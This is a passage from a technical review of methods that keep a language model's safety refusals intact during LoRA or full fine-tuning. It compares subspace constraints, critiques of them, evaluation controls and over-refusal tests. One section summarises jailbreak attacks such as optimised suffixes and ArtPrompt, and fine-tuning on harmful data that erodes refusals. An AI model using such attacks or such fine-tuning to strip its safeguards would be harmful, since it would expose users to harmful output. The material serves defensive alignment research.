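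Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. They tried to reduce the overlap in two ways, by adding a penalty during training and by making the update more orthogonal when merging it into the model. The results were mixed. The most promising method, OrthoMerge-both, was applied after training. It balanced safety and reasoning slightly better than plain LoRA on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), but was slightly less accurate on coding.

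This is only weak evidence for projecting after training, because the improvements were small and AIME has just 30 problems. Still, the result makes sense given the quadratic example. In most modules, plain LoRA's safety updates already overlapped less with the original weights than full fine-tuning's did. If the overlapping part is small, removing it after training does little harm, and adapting to the constraint during training would help little.

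Xue and Mirzasoleiman also object more broadly to restricting updates. Learning to reason typically requires longer training and larger weight changes than ordinary instruction tuning, so they argue that methods such as Safe LoRA are ineffective for reasoning models and that developers should add safety training afterwards. They cite no direct test of Safe LoRA on such a model. Their objection is plausible for AsFT, whose penalty grows with the square of the update. It is less plausible for a null-space adapter, which limits the update's direction but not its size.

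Their alternative, safety training with LoRA, no longer gave a good balance in a later experiment on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. They suggest that a low-rank safety update interferes more with instruction following than with reasoning because instruction following depends on fewer directions.

### Cost and existing adapters

SaLoRA and AsFT both add less than 10% to training time. Correcting an adapter after training takes even less time. Using the shortcut to build C for all 64 query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B takes about half a second on an H100 GPU, so loading the weights probably takes most of the time. Hsu and colleagues keep the alignment differences on disk and load them one layer at a time, which avoids holding a second model in GPU memory.

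The larger difference is in tuning time. Trying five values of λ with AsFT takes five training runs. With Safe LoRA, a developer can train once, keep the original adapter and try five thresholds in a few minutes, although each corrected model still needs its own safety and accuracy tests. If a run takes three hours, AsFT needs about 15 hours of training and Safe LoRA needs three.

A correction after training also works on existing adapters. It needs the adapter, the aligned model and the base model, but none of the fine-tuning data, so it suits an adapter downloaded from someone else or one trained on customer data that the provider has since deleted. A training-time constraint would require retraining the adapter from scratch.

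If the adapter is already merged into the weights, subtracting the aligned weights recovers the update, and the same method applies. Hsu and colleagues did this with a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, replacing its weights with W + C(W_ft − W), where W is the aligned matrix and W_ft the fine-tuned one. In a model trained on purely harmful data, this lowered the harmfulness score from 4.71 to 1.05 and raised the general ability grade from 4.3 to 6.4, about the level of the original aligned model. Here too, restoring the aligned weights would have worked as well.

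## Checking that safety was kept and that the subspace kept it

A constrained model may get a low harmful score because the constraint protected the directions that refusals depend on. But the score would also fall if the constraint had just made the update smaller, because the model would then learn less overall, including less compliance with harmful requests. The model may also have started to refuse more requests of every kind, even harmless ones.

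Estimating a subspace is worth the effort only if the choice of directions matters. If the constraint preserved safety just by making the update smaller, a lower learning rate might work as well, without a base checkpoint or harmful prompts. If the model refuses too much, users lose answers they should get.

| Reason for the low harmful score | Plain LoRA with an update of the same size | Refusals of harmless questions |
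|---|---|---|
| Smaller update | About as safe | Unchanged |
| General refusal | Less safe | More frequent |
| Protected directions | Less safe | Unchanged |

Several of these can be true of the same model, so a developer should measure both columns on the same run.

### Testing whether V is specific to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether V's main directions are specific to safety or involved in learning generally. They added "Linearly" to the title after first releasing the paper in May 2025, which makes the title fit the experiments better because they cover only linear subspaces.

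They took the base and aligned versions of five models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and computed V for each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on three kinds of data:

- useful data: 20,000 mathematics word problems
- harmful data: 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails
- contaminated data: a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful pairs

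They used full fine-tuning for one epoch, without adapters, then edited the finished updates ΔW in two opposite ways. With P as the projector onto V's top k output directions, one edit keeps PΔW and suppresses (I − P)ΔW, and the other does the reverse. They set k as a fraction of the matrix's smaller dimension, so 0.25 means 1,024 directions for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. They measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers to 500 harmful prompts from 1 to 5.

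As controls, they repeated the edits with k directions drawn at random from all of V's singular directions, and with the top k directions of a random matrix.

They also measured the energy kept, which is the share of each update that lies inside the subspace (‖PΔW‖²/‖ΔW‖²). It grew linearly with k, at the same rate for useful and harmful updates, and for V's top directions and random ones. Harmful updates therefore lie no more or less in V's top directions than in random ones, which contradicts the idea behind AsFT that harmful updates lie mainly outside V. For a given k, the projection onto V and the random control projections also leave updates of the same size, so any difference in the model's behaviour comes from the directions.

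### Keeping only V's top directions

The table below shows how much of the effect of fine-tuning remained when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only a quarter of the directions. On Llama-2-7B, for example, fine-tuning on harmful data raised the harmfulness grade from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the top quarter of V's directions gave a grade of 2.34, so 36% of the increase remained. The random quarter of directions comes from the random matrix.

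| Model | Accuracy gain kept, V's top quarter | Accuracy gain kept, random quarter | Added harmfulness kept, V's top quarter | Added harmfulness kept, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that V's top directions strengthen both useful and harmful updates because the model's behaviour is generally more sensitive to changes in them. The two smallest models fit this conclusion well, since the top quarter of directions roughly doubled both effects.

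In the three larger models, however, only the effect on harmfulness is clear. Their accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between V's directions and random ones, which is within the test's error. If anything, V's top directions seem to matter more for harmful updates than for useful ones in these models. That would be a problem for methods that keep updates inside V, because a harmful update would be particularly unsafe in these directions.

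Some of the control figures may be wrong. For the three larger models, five of the six rows of control grades share three of their five values with the matching row in the contaminated-data experiment. Separate training runs would rarely agree this often to two decimal places, so some entries were probably copied by mistake. The results for the two smallest models don't show this pattern, and they support the paper's conclusion best.

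### Removing them from contaminated updates

For the contaminated data, Ponkshe and colleagues describe removing V's top directions, but according to the caption of the table they cite, the projection keeps them. The caption must be correct, and the columns must show the part of the update that remains, because a larger fraction brings the model closer to full fine-tuning. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, accuracy rises from 50% to 58% and the harmfulness grade from 1.58 to 1.92 as the fraction goes from 0.01 to 0.99. The aligned model scored 47% and 1.55, and the fully fine-tuned one 60% and 2.16.

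On this model, V's top directions do better than random ones at the same fraction. They would do worse if the table described removal and its columns gave the share left over.

Read this way, the table repeats the keeping experiment on mixed data. With half the directions kept, V's top directions gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 55% and a harmfulness grade of 1.80. The random matrix gave 52% and 1.68, so V's directions again brought more of both. (An appendix repeats the row for V with accuracies up to three points lower, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain.)

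Ponkshe and colleagues report the results of removing V's top directions only as curves. As they removed more directions, both accuracy and harmfulness fell. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random directions, but accuracy fell faster, so the tradeoff was worse. This is evidence against keeping updates orthogonal to V, just as the previous experiment is evidence against keeping them inside it.

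The removal test has a limit that isn't obvious from the curves. In Llama-2-7B, two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer have 11,008 outputs but only 4,096 inputs, so V has at most 4,096 output directions in those matrices. If the code follows the published formula, removing all of them still leaves 63% of the output space untouched. The same formula would also explain why keeping a fraction of 0.99 doesn't fully restore the effect of fine-tuning.

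Ponkshe and colleagues found that general knowledge scores for the two smaller Qwen models stayed within about one point under every projection, so the changes in harmfulness don't reflect a loss of general ability. Projecting one layer at a time, for ten layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, didn't separate safety from learning either. The results also held for a Llama-3.2-1B model that they had safety-trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

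They also trained two base models only on safe answers and replaced V with the resulting updates, which should contain less unrelated change. But this training hardly made the models safe. Llama-2-7B still had a harmfulness grade of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about the directions of successful safety training.

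### Overlap between useful and harmful updates

Even if V's top directions aren't specific to safety, some other set might be. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest leading output directions that hold a chosen share of its squared norm. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

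where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so the raw value means little without this baseline. In three dimensions, for example, the plane of the first two axes and the plane of the first and third axes have an overlap of 0.5. That is below the 0.67 expected by chance.

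The useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with V, though all pairs overlapped more than the random baseline. The overlap between V and the harmful update was not the largest in any layer of any model. It should have been the largest if a shared safety subspace dominated both safety training and harmful fine-tuning.

This result is good evidence against a large safety subspace, but it can't rule out a small one. If each update needs 500 leading directions and only five of them affect safety, perfect agreement on those five adds 0.01 to the overlap, and a shared answer format could easily have a larger effect. The measure also doesn't account for which inputs an update responds to. Two updates can change the same outputs in response to completely different prompts, so the result has little bearing on null-space adapters.

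Ponkshe and colleagues then applied the same measure to activations. They recorded each layer's activations at the last generated token for 5,000 prompts from each of three sets: competition mathematics, harmful questions from BeaverTails, and toxic statements from ToxiGen. In some models, the activations for one harmful set overlapped more with those for mathematics than with those for the other harmful set. Using earlier tokens, or harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals, didn't change the conclusion.

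However, two sets of activations can have the same leading directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless prompts give (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first axis holds 99% of the squared length in both sets, so their overlap is 1 at any energy threshold up to 99%, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless ones in every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The activation result therefore shows only that a linear signal for harm doesn't dominate the activations, not that the model lacks one.

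### Moving along V and moving inside it

Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe when they moved its weights fairly far along V. This seems to conflict with the finding that harmful updates stay harmful inside V's top directions, but the two experiments tested very different weight changes.

Moving along V changes each entry of the matrix in proportion to the corresponding entry of V, but an update can lie in V's column space and still have a cosine similarity of zero with V, as shown earlier. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with 1,024 kept directions, the updates inside the subspace form a space with about 4.2 million dimensions, and the safety measurement along V covers one of them.

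Both findings can therefore be correct. But AsFT depends on the stronger claim, because its published projector does not constrain any update in V's column space. Ponkshe and colleagues give direct evidence against that claim. On Llama-2-7B, the part of the harmful update inside V's top quarter produced a harmfulness grade of 2.34, compared with 1.74 for the untouched model and 1.91 for random directions.

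AsFT may still protect a model. If its penalty acts mainly as weight decay, as the earlier calculations suggest, it limits harmful updates both inside and outside V. In that case, the experiments cast more doubt on the explanation for AsFT's benefit than on the benefit itself.

### Replies to the critique

Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates instead of training under a constraint, so their findings may not apply to methods that constrain training. Constrained training can learn a task better than a later projection allows, but as the previous section explained, the result isn't necessarily safer. AsFT, SaLoRA and the null-space adapters have all lowered harmful scores during training. But the main experiments for AsFT, SaLoRA, CWAC and SafeAnchor don't compare the chosen subspace with a random one, so whether the choice of subspace matters in constrained training remains mostly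 untested. Ponkshe and colleagues also used full fine-tuning, and their findings may not apply to a rank-8 adapter, which might concentrate its update in a few directions where a full update spreads out.

Another reply is that SaLoRA and the null-space adapters build their subspaces from activations on harmful prompts, which may capture refusals better than V does. Ponkshe and colleagues list SaLoRA among the methods that rely on a distinct safety subspace, but their activation experiment only compares sets of prompts. They never project an update with SaLoRA's matrix or a null-space projector, so their critique applies much more directly to Safe LoRA and AsFT than to activation-based methods.

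They also set a demanding standard. They accept that changing a model's activations along certain directions can strongly affect refusals, but they dispute that a stable, low-dimensional subspace encodes safety and nothing else. A constraint for a single training run doesn't need such a subspace. Its directions only have to stay relevant to safety until the run ends, and they can serve other purposes too, as long as the model can learn the new task in other directions.

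Finally, a constraint can be useful without isolating safety. In the random controls on Qwen-2.5-1.5B with contaminated data, keeping a random half of the directions preserved about 40% of the accuracy gain but less than a quarter of the added harmfulness. The trade was less favourable on Llama-3.2-1B, where it preserved 38% of the gain and 29% to 49% of the added harmfulness. These results give the claim some support, but they also set a higher standard for subspace methods, which should beat an untargeted reduction that needs neither a base checkpoint nor safety data.

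Peng and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to constrain activations as well as weights. They don't dispute it, although half of their own method is a linear projection of the weight updates. That projection alone removed most of the safety damage. So a linear constraint built from harmful inputs can work in practice, but without a control subspace we can't tell whether the harmful inputs were the reason.

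### Controls for a new constraint

The table lists five checks for a developer evaluating a constraint and shows which of the five papers in this section used each one.

| Control | Result that counts against the method | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | It protects refusals as well | Ponkshe and colleagues, after training |
| Update or penalty of matched size | It gives the same safety and accuracy | Only through the random subspaces of Ponkshe and colleagues |
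| Opposite sign | It protects as well at the same update size | Yang and colleagues; Ponkshe and colleagues, after training |
| Harmless-only data | The constrained model loses as much safety as the unconstrained one | All except Ponkshe and colleagues |
| Over-refusal prompts | The model refuses more harmless questions than before | Ponkshe and colleagues, on two models |

A random subspace is an informative control when a method keeps only the part of the update that lies in a small subspace, but it is too weak when a method removes that part. Removing 32 random directions out of 4,096 barely changes a typical update, so the result will look like plain LoRA. SaLoRA removes the 32 strongest directions in the layer's output, which may block far more of the update. A fairer control would remove a subspace of the same rank built from harmless prompts. If this protects refusals equally well,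 the harmful prompts contributed nothing to SaLoRA's protection.

SafeAnchor's main check of its subspace has a similar weakness. Guo and colleagues found that about eight directions held 90% of the variation in gradients on their safety examples, while for a random subset of training data the variation was spread almost evenly across directions. They take this to confirm that safety is low-dimensional. But refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, and repetitive text gives similar gradients whatever its subject. Harmless answers with equally repetitive wording would be a better comparison.

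A developer can run the matched-size control without further training by multiplying the finished plain LoRA adapter's update by several constants between 0 and 1 and recording the harmful score and task accuracy for each. These scores trace a curve showing the trade-off available from shrinking the update alone. A constrained model whose scores fall on that curve gained nothing from its subspace.

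Matching one particular constraint means comparing norms matrix by matrix. For example, the update [[3, 1], [4, 2]] has a squared norm of 30, and keeping only its top row reduces that to 10. Multiplying the whole update by √(10/30), or about 0.58, gives the same reduction without favouring any direction. For a penalty such as AsFT's, the equivalent is the plain norm penalty λ‖BA‖² suggested earlier.

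Reversing a constraint usually changes its strength too. The reverse of SaLoRA would keep only 32 output directions per matrix and remove the other 4,064. The model would probably stay very safe, but only because it could hardly change. In the sign ablation by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the reversed penalty was probably too weak to affect training. Comparing safety at equal update sizes avoids both problems.

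When the fine-tuning data contains no harmful examples, a constraint can't succeed just by slowing the model's learning of harmful answers. But a test on such data is informative only if plain fine-tuning damages safety. On clean news data, plain LoRA had a harmful score of 2.4% and AsFT 1.6%, a difference of about two answers, so that result doesn't show whether the constraint works.

Peng and colleagues reran AsFT with full fine-tuning on sentiment, news and mathematics, a setting where harmless data did a lot of damage to safety. The harmful scores below are averages over the three tasks, and all figures are percentages.

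| Model | Harmful score, unconstrained | Harmful score, AsFT | Mathematics accuracy, unconstrained | Mathematics accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 18.9 | 70.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 17.6 | 75.9 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 33.7 | 72.1 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 29.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 |

AsFT lowered the harmful score on every model, so its benefit extends beyond its inventors' own experiments. It also lowered mathematics accuracy on every model, by more than 30 points on two of them. A penalty that mainly keeps the update small would have this effect. But Peng and colleagues may not have tuned AsFT as carefully as their own method, and several other defences lost even more accuracy. On medical questions, where AsFT lost little accuracy, its harmful scores were between 9% and 20%, compared with 47% to 61% for unconstrained training.

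XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Ponkshe and colleagues found refusal rates on harmless prompts of 3% to 4% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 5% to 6% for Qwen-2.5-3B, whatever the projection. These low rates rule out general refusal as an explanation for their results. But they had trained these models on harmful or contaminated data, which rewards compliance, so a constrained model trained on harmless data could behave differently.

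The other papers' main experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether the constrained models refuse ordinary requests. The four models trained with CWAC scored within about two points of unconstrained training on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, and would probably have lost more if they had refused many ordinary requests. SafeAnchor's conversation quality was also slightly higher than plain LoRA's (6.21 against 6.08 out of 10).

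Checking for refusals of harmless questions matters most for SaLoRA. Mistral answered fewer harmful requests after SaLoRA fine-tuning than before it, and a general increase in refusals would produce the same result. Chat models already refuse some harmless questions before fine-tuning, so the useful measure is the change in that rate.

### Jailbreak prompts

A model can refuse plain harmful requests and still comply when someone disguises them. SaLoRA kept Llama-3.1-8B about as safe as before against the jailbreak suffix described earlier, but Li and colleagues had optimised that suffix on other models. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned weights could optimise a suffix against that model directly, which would be a harder test.

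Yang and colleagues tried two other attacks on AsFT. One disguises a harmful request and has the model reconstruct it, and the other, ArtPrompt, draws the forbidden words as pictures made of text characters. They report that AsFT remained robust against both.

In the SafeAnchor experiments, Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and code, then attacked it by adding an optimised suffix to the prompts. The model trained with SafeAnchor still refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for plain LoRA and 54.6% for SafeGrad, a rival method that removes gradients conflicting with safety. The attack was weak, using only 20 optimisation steps instead of the usual 500, so the absolute refusal rates are probably too high.

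Guo and colleagues report that SafeAnchor's lead over SafeGrad was larger under attack (23.8 points) than on their ordinary safety score (17.8 points). They take this as a sign that protecting the subspace makes the model more robust than ordinary tests show. But the ordinary score averages refusals with truthfulness and social bias, which could hide a larger difference in refusals. The comparison would need both methods' refusal rates on ordinary tests.

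### Heavy contamination

Yang and colleagues raised the share of harmful data to 60% and report that AsFT remained safe and effective. A second judge model gave closely matching results, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on one classifier.

AsFT did much worse in the rerun by Peng and colleagues. On sentiment classification with Llama-2-7B, its harmful score was 38.5% at p = 0.05 and 45.8% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, where both groups have results for this task, AsFT removed about half of the harmful answers in the rerun and nearly 90% in the original experiment. The original experiment used 1,000 examples and rank-8 adapters, while Peng and colleagues used full fine-tuning on more data, so AsFT may depend on the update already being small.

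The rerun also casts doubt on AsFT's tolerance of high learning rates. Its harmful score rose from 47% to 82% as the learning rate increased to 10⁻⁴, about the same as with no constraint. Yang and colleagues had found low harmful scores over a wide range of learning rates. Anyone applying AsFT outside its original settings should therefore retune λ and the learning rate.

### Which models have been tested

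Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, is the only model that all five papers cover.

| Work | Models | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| AsFT (Yang and colleagues) | Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 | 9 billion |
| SaLoRA (Li and colleagues) | Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral | 13 billion |
| Test of V's directions (Ponkshe and colleagues) | Llama-2, Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion |
| CWAC (Peng and colleagues) | Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2 | 9 billion |
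| SafeAnchor (Guo and colleagues) | Llama-2, Mistral | 7 billion |

The independent comparisons described earlier include two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, but these are even smaller. SaLoRA gave little protection on either when the data contained harmful examples, so success on Llama-2 does not reliably predict success on newer models.

CWAC and SafeAnchor date from April 2026, and neither covers a larger model or one trained for extended reasoning. Peng and colleagues list larger models and subtler safety failures as open problems. Guo and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models but warn that the number of safety directions may change. They also cite evidence that larger models return more readily to their pretrained behaviour after further training. If so, a constraint that works at 7 billion parameters could be too weak at 70 billion.

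Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and a subspace built from short refusals might not cover the activations in those steps. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* doesn't settle this, because it adds safety training to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model instead of protecting existing refusals during later fine-tuning.
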